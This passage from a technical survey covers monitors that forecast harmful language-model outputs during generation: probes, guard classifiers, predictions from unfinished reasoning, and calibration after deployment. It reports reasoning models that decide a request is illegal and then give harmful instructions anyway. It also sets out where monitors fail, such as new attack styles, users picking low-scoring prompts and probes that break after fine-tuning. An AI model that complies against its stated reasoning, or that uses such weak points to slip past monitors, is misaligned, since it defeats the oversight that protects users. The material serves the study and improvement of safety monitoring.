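The researchers trained the harm probe on FineHarm and tested AERIC on two other datasets. Using Qwen3-8B's activations, AERIC had an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of dialogues in which harm depends on context, and 0.858 on Harmful Advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 0.683 and 0.822, respectively.

These figures use the value of $m_t$ at the end of the response, when nothing remains to be forecast, so they don't measure anticipation. The central probe should give a low score there whether or not the response was harmful, because of how its label is defined and because any harm began long before. On Harmful Advice, this probe alone had an AUROC of 0.687. Adding the probe for supportive answers, whose training did include text after the start of harm, raised the AUROC to 0.843.

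A second test measured how often alarms came early. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of FineHarm's harmless responses would trigger it. They gave 320 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B and instructed it to answer without refusals or disclaimers. *AERIC* reports alarms on 57.5% of the answers within 8 tokens and on 64.4% within 64, compared with 10.6% within 64 tokens for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

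Nobody labelled these answers, so the alarm rates aren't detection rates. The instruction removes many opening refusals, but every prompt is still harmful. Nearly nine in ten of AERIC's alarms came in the first 8 tokens, as one would expect if it reacts mainly to the prompt. Testing harmless requests under the same instruction would have shown whether this is the case. The baselines also kept their usual thresholds, so the monitors weren't compared at equal false-alarm rates.

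AERIC's clearest advantage is its cost. It increased the time to generate an answer by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

### Classifiers in production

Developers of commercial models face the same choice between forecasting and detection. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare two designs for the output classifier in Anthropic's earlier system for blocking jailbreaks. One outputs its verdict as the next word, and the other uses a *value head*, an added layer that outputs a score at every token. The first design performed better, but they chose the value head because it made streaming answers to users simpler. According to Kavumba and colleagues, this classifier was trained to predict the finished answer's label from each prefix, which makes it a forecaster.

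The probes in Anthropic's later system are closer to detectors. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results by smoothing the scores of neighbouring tokens and giving the highest-scoring tokens more weight in training. A probe that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the model.

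Cunningham and colleagues describe their classifiers as "calibrated to 0.1% refusal rates" on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. This means they set each classifier's threshold to block one exchange in 1,000, not that the scores are probabilities.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares ways of combining a probe's readings at different tokens into one score. Averaging, the simplest, works well for classifying a whole text, but an alarm based on the average may come late in a long answer, for the same reason that the averaged readings of Chrabąszcz and colleagues became unresponsive.

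### What the results imply about calibration

The research papers report classification, ranking and timing, as this table shows.

| Monitor | What its training labels describe | Main type | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | Harm in the current word and in the whole response | Detection | F1, share of response read |
| Classifiers of Mishra and colleagues | Harm in the complete answer | Detection | AUPRC, F1 |
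| ForeSight | Harm in the complete answer | Forecast | F1, accuracy |
| StreamGuard | Average harm over sampled continuations | Forecast | F1, timing |
| AERIC | Harm within 16 tokens, plus two other signals | Mixed | AUROC, AUPRC, early alarms |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Harm already in the text | Detection | F1, timing |

The studies of SCM, ForeSight, StreamGuard and AERIC report no Brier score, ECE or reliability diagram, nor do Mishra and colleagues. Kavumba and colleagues use "benign calibration" to mean a low false-alarm rate. Only the ProbGuard study provides direct evidence on the calibration of any monitor in the table. In that study, Qwen3Guard-Stream was the best baseline on average but far less accurate than ProbGuard.

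SCM's token scores can't be treated as the probability that a response will be harmful, because its training data labels every "the" and "of" in a harmful sentence as harmless. If SCM learned those labels well, its score would drop at each such word and rise again at the next noun. A count of the high-scoring tokens so far would be a better starting point for a forecast.

The scores from Mishra and colleagues' classifiers need correction even on complete answers. Training gave extra weight to harmful examples for Llama Guard and oversampled them for two other classifiers. Both practices inflate the scores by an amount the operator can calculate. Another classifier's loss function gave less weight to easy examples, which also distorts probabilities. Only the DeBERTa classifier was trained on natural proportions with an ordinary loss, and like the others, it was not trained on prefixes.

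ForeSight shows signs of extreme overconfidence. In the one case printed in full, the forecast risk was 71% with the original first token and less than one in a million with a new one. Llama has only about 2,600 unanimously labeled answers across all five benchmarks, far too few to support such a small probability. The researchers also dropped every answer on which the three judges disagreed, which was 24% of Llama's answers and 13% of Qwen's. Forecasts that fit the remaining clear cases would probably be too close to 0 or 1 for ordinary traffic.

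AERIC's scores aren't probabilities, and their scale differs between models. The threshold that met the 10% limit was 1.39 for Qwen3-8B and 2.66 for Gemma, the other model tested.

StreamGuard is the most likely to be calibrated because, like ProbGuard, it learned from the average outcome of sampled continuations. However, its continuations came from four models, and a version of Qwen3Guard judged them. At the last token, its training uses the dataset's own label instead, so the forecast may jump there when the judge and the dataset disagree.

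Disagreement about what counts as harm limits calibration for every monitor in the table. Qwen3Guard-Stream's strict setting treats controversial text as unsafe, and its loose setting treats it as safe. The strict setting had the higher F1 on the Aegis prompts (85.7% against 75.5%), but the loose setting had the higher F1 on the prompts in OpenAI's moderation set (80.3% against 74.0%).

#### What a reanalysis could test

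Mishra and colleagues released their corpus, code and models, so other researchers can compute the missing scores. They could run each classifier after 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens, recalibrate it at each position on the validation answers, and report its Brier score and a reliability diagram on the test answers. Comparing these scores with those of a recalibrated prompt-only classifier would show how much the generated text improves the forecast. Comparing them with those of a program that only looks for refusal phrases would show how much of that improvement comes from recognizing refusals.

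The corpus also contains about 490 prompts that some models answered harmfully and others harmlessly. A monitor that reads only the prompt can't tell these answers apart. Reading the answer could let a monitor separate them just by recognizing which model is writing, so the researchers would have to compare its scores with each model's rate of harmful answers.

The test set is large enough only for a rough check of calibration. It has about 250 harmful answers, probably from fewer than 100 prompts, so the margins of error for high forecasts would be wide.

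FineHarm's word labels allow a more direct test of foresight. A researcher could take every response with no harmful words in its first 50, recalibrate SCM's scores at that point, and check how well they predict harm later in the response. A monitor that only detects harm already present would do no better than the base rate on these responses. The calibration would apply only to FineHarm's mixture, in which 44% of responses are harmful. The researcher would also have to make sure that SCM wasn't just recognizing text from the uncensored model.

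Both datasets have only one outcome per answer, so researchers can't use either one to measure how close a monitor comes to the best possible forecast. They could measure this for the corpus of Mishra and colleagues by sampling new continuations, because all seven models that wrote the answers have public weights.

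## How well does unfinished reasoning predict a harmful answer?

The judge evaluates only the answer, so harmful text in a chain of thought doesn't guarantee that the output will be judged harmful. A model may reason about how an attack would work and then refuse, or it may recognize that a request is illegal and comply anyway. In one example from Chan and colleagues, the model reasoned that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave harmful instructions in its answer.

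A model's reasoning can shift towards compliance over many sentences. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sentences of a reasoning chain into 16 kinds of behaviour, such as suppressing a refusal, rationalizing compliance and breaking a harmful task into steps. Existing monitors performed much worse as the distinctions became finer, though fine-tuning helped substantially. The labels describe sentences the model has already written, so they show how harm develops but don't give the probability that the answer will be harmful.

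### Answers from truncated chains

Chan and colleagues tested five open reasoning models that developers had made by training safety-trained models further on science and math problems, which tends to weaken refusals. All prompts were harmful and came from three benchmarks, StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. The models gave an answer after each sentence of reasoning, and the benchmarks' own classifiers labelled these answers. For s1.1-7B, 313 StrongReject prompts with about 33 sentences of reasoning each gave 10,263 labelled prefixes.

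The probe is a logistic regression fitted to activations compressed to 50 numbers. The researchers compared it with monitors that use the text instead: GPT-4.1-nano, ModernBERT (a small language model they fine-tuned on the same labels), and the benchmarks' harm classifiers, which they ran on the reasoning as if it were an answer.

The F1 scores treat *safe* answers as the class to detect because they were rarer. A monitor that called every answer safe would have a respectable F1. If a share $p$ of the answers is safe, its precision is $p$ and its recall is 1, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. The table includes this value, calculated from the approximate share of safe answers.

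| Writing model and benchmark | Safe answers | F1 if all called safe | F1, best text monitor | F1, probe | AUPRC, best text monitor | AUPRC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 27% | 43% | 52% | 69% | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 24% | 39% | 52% | 71% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 33% | 50% | 65% | 74% | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 14% | 25% | 47% | 55% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
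| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 45% | 62% | 67% | 75% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 23% | 37% | 44% | 56% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| R1-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 26% | 41% | 52% | 58% | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The probe had the highest F1 in every setting, but its advantage in ranking was less consistent. By AUPRC, it was clearly ahead for s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, level with the best text classifier for two models, and behind it for R1-Llama-8B. F1 depends on a single threshold, and the harm classifiers' thresholds were meant for answers rather than reasoning. Choosing new thresholds might close part of the F1 gap.

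Some text monitors had lower F1 scores than a baseline that calls everything safe. On s1.1-32B, GPT-4.1-nano scored 52%, while the baseline would score 62%.

People did no better than the text monitors. Seven computer science graduate students predicted the outcome of 60 chains. Those who had first seen 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52%, and the others averaged 57%. With only 60 test cases, that difference could easily be chance. The trained group also agreed with each other less. Several students said the answer could contradict the chain, whether the chain looked safe or flagged the harm.

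An F1 score for safe answers measures only indirectly how well the probe catches harmful ones. If the probe's 69% F1 on StrongReject comes from equal precision and recall, it catches about 89% of the harmful answers and flags 31% of the safe ones. If those rates held where 3.6% of outputs are harmful, about one flag in ten would be right. The experiment also didn't include harmless requests, which make up most ordinary traffic.

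### Predicting further ahead

Chan and colleagues tested forecasts of later answers by varying how many sentences of reasoning the probe received and how many were still to come. They used s1.1-7B with up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning and trained a separate probe for each combination. After 30 to 40 sentences, the F1 stayed between about 50% and 60% even for an answer 50 sentences later. With at most five sentences, it fell to between 35% and 40% for distant answers.

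Probes trained only on immediate answers predicted later ones even better. The researchers suggest that the model may largely settle on complying or refusing early in its reasoning. The amount of training data could also explain the result. Each chain gives these probes one example per sentence, but gives only one example to a probe trained for a particular number of sentences seen and sentences to come.

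In a further test, the probe predicted the answer at the end of the chain. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50% when given none of the reasoning to between 75% and 80% when given all of it. F1 rose steadily for both short and long chains from this model, but levelled off for the R1 models. Since the probe reached about 50% before any reasoning, much of its final performance came from the prompt.

Even the "full" chains may not have ended naturally. They averaged 33, 64, 126 and 239 sentences under limits of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. This nearly proportional growth suggests that the limit usually cut the reasoning off. If so, the probe was predicting the answer after a fixed amount of reasoning. That answer may be more or less harmful than the one the model would eventually give, just as a false hint in mathematics changed immediate answers far more than final ones.

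The probe's scores also need correction before they can be read as risks. Chan and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight in training. If the weights made both classes count equally, which is the usual choice, a score of 50% on StrongReject corresponds to a risk of about 73%. The scores understate the risk there because harmful outputs were more common than harmless ones. The researchers report no calibration results and leave better calibration to future work.

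### Reading the whole chain

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and R1 families. Their probes used activations from the prompt and the chain of thought to predict whether WildGuard, a guard model, would label the final answer harmful. The main test set, from WildGuardMix, contains both harmful and harmless prompts.

*Pooling*, which combines activations from all the tokens so far, greatly improved prediction. Probes that used each feature's highest value had an average AUROC of 0.925, and probes that averaged the activations had 0.913. Probes that used only the last token had 0.72, and they did worse than both pooled versions in all 28 combinations of writing model and training data. Their readings also fluctuated far too much to be sequentially calibrated risks.

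The probe didn't need training on reasoning to rank answers well. One version learned from existing labelled conversations inserted into a fixed template. On Qwen3-14B it had an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.972 for a probe trained on the model's own chains and outcomes. But the template labels describe whether a finished conversation contains harm, so the scores of a detector trained on them may not be close to the probability of future harm, even if it ranks future answers well.

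The researchers also measured how ranking improved as the chain grew, using a second classifier. This was a random forest trained on 55 features of the probe's sequence of readings, including the average, slope, jumps and last value. These results are averages over the seven models.

| Reasoning seen | AUROC for harm |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.888 |
| 100 tokens | 0.897 |
| 500 tokens | 0.938 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.943 |
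| 4,000 tokens | 0.944 |

Half of the chains had fewer than about 600 tokens, so little improvement was possible after 1,000. The prompts probably explain much of the high starting value, because telling harmful requests from harmless ones already predicts fairly well which answers will be harmful. Chan and colleagues used only harmful prompts, so their probe couldn't rely on this distinction, and comparing the two sets of results doesn't show which probe is better.

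#### A probe that ranked answers backwards

The same probes did much worse on Aegis, another safety dataset. AUROC fell from 0.862 on WildGuardMix to 0.307 on Aegis for Gemma 4 12B, and from 0.817 to 0.462 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma. Both Aegis results are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the probes tended to score harmful answers lower than harmless ones.

Operators normally convert a monitor's scores into risk estimates before using them. If an operator did this for the Gemma 4 12B scores using WildGuardMix, the resulting forecasts on Aegis would tend to be highest for the safest answers and would almost certainly score worse than always forecasting the base rate. A base-rate correction wouldn't help because it doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

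The sequence of probe readings still contained useful information. A random forest trained only on WildGuardMix reached an AUROC of 0.802 on Aegis for the 12B model and 0.835 for the 31B model. Retraining it on Aegis data, with the probe unchanged, raised these to 0.933 and 0.907. Across 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, the random forest added 22 AUROC points on average where the probe's AUROC was below 0.7. Where the probe's AUROC was above 0.8, the average gain was zero, and the random forest was significantly worse than the probe in 14 of those 49 cases.

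### When reasoning and answer disagree

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also used WildGuard to classify the reasoning and the answer separately. It labeled the reasoning safe but the answer harmful in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

How serious this is depends on the judge. In one example, a model's reasoning included a plan to suggest harmless prank calls, and its answer suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker. WildGuard labelled that answer harmful, but other judges might not. In a clearer example, a user asked for simulated bullying messages that encourage suicide, supposedly for research. The model's reasoning included a plan to avoid content that was actually harmful, but its answer contained such messages.

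Disagreement between the reasoning and the answer limits a text monitor's sharpness but needn't harm its calibration. Suppose that 5% of the reasoning chains that look safe lead to harmful answers. A monitor that can't tell these apart from the rest should assign every safe-looking chain a 5% risk. That forecast is calibrated, and an operator can act on it. A forecast of zero would be miscalibrated because it treats safe-looking reasoning as proof of a safe answer.

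Activations contain some signs of harm that are not visible in the text. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the researchers collected 508 harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the safe answers. The pooled probe caught 38.4% of the 508 harmful answers and the random forest caught 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

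By definition, WildGuard's verdict on the reasoning missed all 508 cases. Another text monitor might catch some of them, but the researchers didn't test one on them. WildGuard may also have mislabeled some of the 508 answers, and no monitor should be expected to predict those errors.

### Text or activations?

Activations give a monitor information specific to the model that is writing. A probe can learn from examples how that model usually continues from such reasoning, while a separate reader of the text has to guess. The model computes its activations from the prompt and the tokens written so far, so in principle anyone with that text and the model's parameters could reproduce them. The text and parameters also determine the risk, once the sampling settings are fixed.

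Published comparisons tend to favour the probes for other reasons too. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues had three language models predict the outcome from the text, their AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, well below those of pooled probes trained on the models' own chains. But these language models received only the reasoning, without the user's request or any training examples, whereas the probes had access to the request through the activations and had learned from labelled data.

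The ModernBERT comparison is fairer in that respect because ModernBERT learned from the same labels as the probe of Chan and colleagues. It still did worse than the probe, but it is a small model that had to learn from a few hundred prompts what the writing model's activations may already represent. A larger text model trained on many outcomes would be a stronger test.

A later experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap. It ran a similar test on reasoning prefixes from R1-Qwen-7B. Two language models read the question and the unfinished reasoning, and a linear probe used the activations at the last token. The researchers then trained R1-Qwen-7B to make its reasoning more informative and repeated the test. The training rewards a chain of reasoning if it makes the model's answer more probable than other chains for the same prompt do.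 It uses no harm labels or monitor feedback.

The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe answers classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%.

| Benchmark | Better text monitor, before | Probe, before | Better text monitor, after | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 80.2% |
| StrongReject | 68.1% | 74.1% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
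| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 73.6% |

The probe outperformed the text monitor throughout, but by at most eight percentage points. Training the model being monitored helped the text monitor about as much as switching to a probe would have. Some of this improvement may come from changes in the model's behaviour, since harmful answers became rarer on two of the three benchmarks.

Anwar and colleagues also report F1 for safe answers, which was about 80% for the probe before training. Most answers in their test were safe, which may explain why this score is higher than the 56% that Chan and colleagues found for the same writing model on StrongReject. If the reported rates of unsafe behaviour apply to the test prefixes, calling every answer safe would have given an F1 between 82% and 88%.

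On StrongReject, R1-Qwen-7B gave harmful answers about 77% of the time in one study and 31% in the other, possibly because of differences in sampling, reasoning length or judging. With base rates this different, a monitor calibrated under one study's conditions would have been badly wrong under the other's.

For an operator who runs the model generating the text, a pooled probe is a better starting point than a monitor that reads the text, because it takes little extra compute and has usually ranked outcomes better. The text is still useful as a second source, especially when the data are unlike the probe's training data. These three studies don't establish whether either method gives accurate *probabilities*, because none reports a Brier score, an ECE or a reliability diagram for its forecasts of harm.

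### Calibration results from mathematics

Research on mathematical reasoning has measured the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines as the partial solution's value. These safety studies leave out the corresponding measurement of risk, the probability that the final answer will be harmful.

#### Good calibration on familiar problems only

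Park and colleagues found that a leading reward model had an ECE of 0.51 on AIME problems. With the same writing model, its ECE was only 0.11 on MATH500, a set of easier problems closer to its training data. On AIME, 97% of the squared error came from forecasts that were too high.

Retraining on rollouts brought the ECE on AIME below 0.1 for all six writing models, but a low ECE can hide large errors in forecasts of rare outcomes, including harm. Llama-3.1-8B solves only 2.7% of AIME problems, so its successes are about as rare as harm in the running example. After retraining, the ECE for this model was 0.08, but it was 0.40 when every bin of forecasts was given equal weight. Most forecasts were low and roughly right, but the few high ones, which would trigger alarms in a safety monitor, seem to have remained far too high.

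Park and colleagues also show what miscalibration does to a decision. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

$$N=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up. This gives 7 attempts at $p=0.5$ and 44 at $p=0.1$. The researchers let the reward model's forecast set the number, up to 64. With the original forecasts, the rule made about one attempt per problem, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of MATH500. With cautious forecasts from the retrained version, it made about 41 attempts on average and solved 46%, close to the 48% it solved with all 64. The original reward model picked the best attempt in every case, so the difference came from the forecasts that set the number of attempts and not from better ranking.

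In the application studied in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), overestimating success is the more serious error, so the paper reports a "positive Brier score", which counts squared error only when the forecast is too high. The equivalent for harm would count squared error only when the forecast is too low. Neither is a proper score, because a forecaster can get a zero on the first by always predicting certain failure and on the second by always predicting certain harm. Either score should therefore be reported alongside the ordinary Brier score.

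#### Confidence throughout a chain

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to calibrating a probe on unfinished reasoning. Wang, Zuo and colleagues stop a model at several points in its reasoning and force it to answer several times from each. They then train the probe, a small neural network, to predict the share of correct answers at each point, using the logarithmic score.

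The writing model trains on a reward for correct final answers plus a *margin*. The margin is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half of the forced answers were right, minus its average confidence at the other points. It isn't a proper score, because confidences of 1 and 0 would maximize it even if the true chances were 60% and 40%. But it trains only the writing model, and the probe still learns from the logarithmic score, which doesn't reward exaggerated confidence.

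On five math benchmarks, the method lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.101 to 0.091, while training the model only on correct final answers raised it to 0.130. Both kinds of training raised accuracy from 54% to about 62%. However, training only on final answers improved the probe's calibration on three benchmarks outside mathematics, so it doesn't always make calibration worse.

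The results for individual benchmarks show the direction of the errors. "Overconfidence" is the part of the ECE from bins where confidence exceeded accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89% | 0.133 | 0.000 |
| AMC | 79% | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| OlympiadBench | 56% | 0.068 | 0.002 |
| AIME 2024 | 49% | 0.061 | 0.049 |
| AIME 2025 | 36% | 0.123 | 0.120 |

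The probe was underconfident on the easiest problems and overconfident on the hardest, as if its scores only partly accounted for difficulty. Many of these errors would cancel in a pooled reliability diagram.

Wang and colleagues measured calibration at different lengths of reasoning, and their method had the lowest expected calibration error at nearly every length. At each length, they forced the model to stop and answer, and compared the forecast with that answer. The forecasts at different lengths were therefore about different events, so the results can't show whether successive forecasts of one final answer change by the right amount.

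#### What carries over to harm

ProbGuard's training method carries over most directly to unfinished reasoning. Its developers trained a pooled probe on rollouts from the opening tokens of ordinary answers, and a developer could do much the same with rollouts from several points in a chain of thought. If the model continued naturally from each point, the probe would be trained to predict the answer that follows the full reasoning, rather than one forced early.

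Harm monitors may make the same kind of errors. If a probe's forecasts stay too close to the average of its training data, they will be too low for prompts that are unusually likely to produce harm, such as a new and effective jailbreak. This is a conjecture, since nobody has published the corresponding table for harm. An evaluator could test it by comparing forecast and observed risk separately for each kind of attack.

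The timing of the evidence probably doesn't carry over from mathematical errors to harmful answers. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied their random forest to mathematical errors, the AUROC was 0.857 after 5% of the chain and 0.842 at the end. For harm, it rose from 0.906 to 0.944. Early signs of a wrong answer may mostly reflect the difficulty of the problem, which doesn't change while the model works on it. The decision to comply with a harmful request can change during the reasoning, so later sentences add more information to forecasts of harm. Math researchers can also compare a final answer with a known solution, as the tests of alarms on mathematical reasoning did, whereas calibration for harm depends on a judge whose errors can be larger than the risks being measured.

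## Does calibration hold once the monitor is in use?

The tests described so far let every output finish, so each forecast had an outcome to compare it with. A monitor in use cuts off the outputs with the highest forecasts, so the operator doesn't see the outcomes that would show whether high forecasts are right.

### What the finished outputs hide

Monitor B from the running example gives 50 of 1,000 outputs a risk of 60%, and 30 of these would be harmful if completed. It gives the other 950 a risk of 0.63%, and 6 of these are harmful. If the operator stops every output whose forecast reaches 50%, only the 950 finish. The monitor's evaluation scores then depend on what the operator does with the 50 stopped outputs.

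| Treatment of the 50 stopped outputs | Apparent harm at a forecast of 60% | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | unknown | 0.0063 | 0% |
| Count them as harmless | 0% | 0.0240 | −302% |
| Count them as harmful | 100% | 0.0140 | 74% |
| Use their true outcomes | 60% | 0.0180 | 48% |

Leaving out the stopped generations gives the best Brier score but no skill, because all the remaining forecasts are equal. Counting them as harmful hides the 20 false alarms. Counting them as harmless is the most dangerous choice if the operator also recalibrates on these labels, because the monitor would then forecast zero where it used to forecast 60%, and it would stop nothing.

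Counting stopped outputs as harmless does measure how much harm reached users. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in a simplified medical setting, a risk model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it hasn't affected any patient's outcome. Either the doctors treated the same patients as before, or the changes in treatment had no effect. Likewise, if 60% of monitor B's stopped outputs still harmed users, stopping them would have achieved nothing. A useful monitor should therefore look miscalibrated against the harm that reaches users, so its calibration has to be measured against what would have happened without it.

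The same applies to ranking. Suppose doctors used to treat nobody and now treat the patients with the highest predicted risk. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a fall in AUROC then means the model helped patients, and a rise means it harmed them.

### Treated patients in clinical research

Many medical models predict a patient's risk of a bad outcome without treatment, but the patients available for testing them have often been treated. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) simulated this problem in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*. They fitted a model to 1,000 untreated patients, about 20% of whom had the outcome, and tested it on 1,000 others. Half the test patients got a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome.

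The researchers compared three analyses. The first ignored treatment, the second excluded treated patients, and the third excluded them but weighted each untreated patient by the inverse of the chance of staying untreated. This weighting lets untreated high-risk patients represent similar patients who were treated. If no patients had been treated, the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes would have been 1.00 and the AUROC 0.67.

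| Who got treatment | Analysis | Observed ÷ predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often high-risk patients | Ignore treatment | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| More often high-risk patients | Leave out the treated | 1.01 | 0.65 |
| More often high-risk patients | Leave out and weight | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Nearly everyone above 18% risk | Ignore treatment | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Nearly everyone above 18% risk | Leave out the treated | 1.01 | 0.60 |
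| Nearly everyone above 18% risk | Leave out and weight | 0.98 | 0.57 |

Weighting worked when treatment depended only loosely on risk. When nearly everyone above a cut-off was treated, weighting gave the worst AUROC of the three methods, and its ratio varied about five times as much between simulations as it would have without treatment. Leaving out treated patients gave a ratio of 1.01, but that figure describes mainly low-risk patients, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

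A monitor that stops every output above a threshold is an extreme example of the second case. None of those outputs finish, so there are no completed high-risk outputs to weight.

Unrecorded reasons for treatment caused even larger errors. When a strong risk factor was missing from the data and also influenced who got treatment, excluding treated people gave a ratio of about 0.4, with or without weights, even though the model's predictions were right on average. Human reviewers who stop outputs for reasons that the logs don't record would create the same problem.

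### Recovering the missing outcomes

Unlike doctors, the operator of a language model can run the monitor silently before launching it, scoring all traffic and stopping nothing. Every output then finishes and its outcome can be observed, so testing calibration is as simple as on a benchmark. But any harm that the monitor could have prevented reaches users during the trial, and the results describe traffic from before users had a monitor to react to.

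After launch, the operator can finish stopped outputs offline. The user sees only the stopped answer, while the model continues from the saved prefix and a judge labels the result. Because the model samples its tokens at random, a continuation generated with the same settings is as valid a sample of the risk as the one the alarm prevented. This takes extra compute, and the operator has to store harmful text securely and limit who reads it. The method is harder to apply to agents, because continuing a task may require real actions or a realistic copy of the environment.

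The operator can save compute by finishing only a random sample of the stopped outputs. Suppose monitor B scores 100,000 outputs a week and stops 5,000. The operator finishes 500 of these, and the judge finds about 300 harmful. Each represents ten stopped outputs, so the estimate is 3,000 harmful outputs, and the observed frequency at a forecast of 60% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The other 95,000 outputs also need checking, because about 600 of them are harmful. A random 2% contains 1,900 outputs, of which about 12 are harmful. Each of these represents 50 outputs, and chance alone leaves the estimate of missed harm between about 310 and 1,050.

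The same weights give an unbiased Brier score for all traffic:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{c_i}\,(f_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the chance that the operator has output $i$ labelled and $d_i$ is 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. Every output needs a known chance above zero, and a random draw has to make the selection, not a reviewer's judgement. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate of total harm is most precise when the chance is proportional to $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, where $r$ is the risk. For monitor B, that means sampling stopped outputs about six times as often as the rest, which is close to the rates in the example.

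### When the same score means a different risk

Suppose a new style of attack appears, and monitor B now gives its 60% forecast to only 6 of the 36 harmful outputs, down from 30. It still gives that forecast to 20 harmless outputs. Then 6 of the 26 outputs forecast at 60% are harmful, or 23%, and 30 of the 974 forecast at 0.63% are harmful, or 3.1%. The base rate hasn't changed, so the base-rate correction wouldn't change either forecast. Recalibrating on new labels would correct the percentages, but the monitor's skill would still be only 3%, down from 48%. Only a monitor that can detect the new attacks could restore that skill.

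New users and new topics can have similar effects. People may also select prompts that score low, which would make low-scoring generations harmful more often in live traffic than in testing.

Replacing the model that writes the outputs changes which prompts draw harmful answers, as well as how many do. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, and 159 of those did so from only one. Another 43 drew harmful answers from all three Gemma models and no other model. A monitor that had learned which prompts are risky for Gemma would often be wrong about Qwen. How well a guard model performs also depends on which model wrote the response. According to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, the original Llama Guard's F1 on responses to jailbreak prompts ranged from 44% to 75% across the ten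 models that wrote them.

Updating a model can make its probes unreliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested fixed probes on updated models. Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision, mostly left the probes' performance intact, but fine-tuning often reduced it. Performance fell most for probes that detect private information, while probes that detect whether a model refuses or complies were comparatively stable. Duan recommends revalidating probes by default after fine-tuning.

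#### Frozen alarm rules on new cases

Gao's study tested whether alarm rules still work on new data without adjustment. It covered four tasks: recognizing high-stakes requests, predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse, predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in its data (AgentDojo), and predicting failures of an agent using a customer-management web application. For each task, Gao compared a monitor of the visible text, a probe, and a combination of the two, and set the thresholds on separate calibration cases. For the two agent tasks, Gao also fixed the protocol before collecting the test results, used the test set once, and kept failed runs in the records.

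These are the probes' false-alarm rates on the test cases:

| Task | Harmless calibration cases | Limit of 5% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% | 18.7% |
| Web application | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

The probes' thresholds transferred on the first two tasks. Some of the refusal requests also appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that didn't, the probe's false-alarm rates were 1.8% and 6.4%, so the overlap doesn't explain the success. However, staying within the 5% limit meant that the probes caught only 50% of the high-stakes requests and 72% of the refusals.

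On AgentDojo, the other two monitors also exceeded the 10% limit, with false-alarm rates of 20%. A different base rate can't cause this, because the false-alarm rate involves only harmless cases. The scores of harmless cases must have risen, and the base-rate correction assumes that such shifts don't happen. A translation from scores to probabilities fitted on the calibration tasks would probably have been wrong too.

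The size of the excess depends on Gao's rule that a false alarm in any of ten attempts counts against the monitor. In a later analysis with one attempt per case and new thresholds, the text monitor raised 3 false alarms in 34 cases and the combined monitor raised 4, about what a 10% limit allows.

### Errors in one language, topic or attack type

A monitor can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every group of users. Suppose it assigns a 10% risk to each of 1,000 outputs, and 100 of them are harmful. Of the 800 in English, 48 (6%) are harmful, and of the 200 in other languages, 52 (26%) are. The reliability diagram shows perfect calibration, but the forecast understates the risk in other languages by a factor of 2.6. An operator who orders extra checks when the forecast risk is at least 20% would check none of those 200 outputs.

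*Multicalibration* is a stricter standard that rules this out. The evaluator chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires that

$$E[\,Y-f \mid f=v,\ \text{output in group } g\,]=0$$

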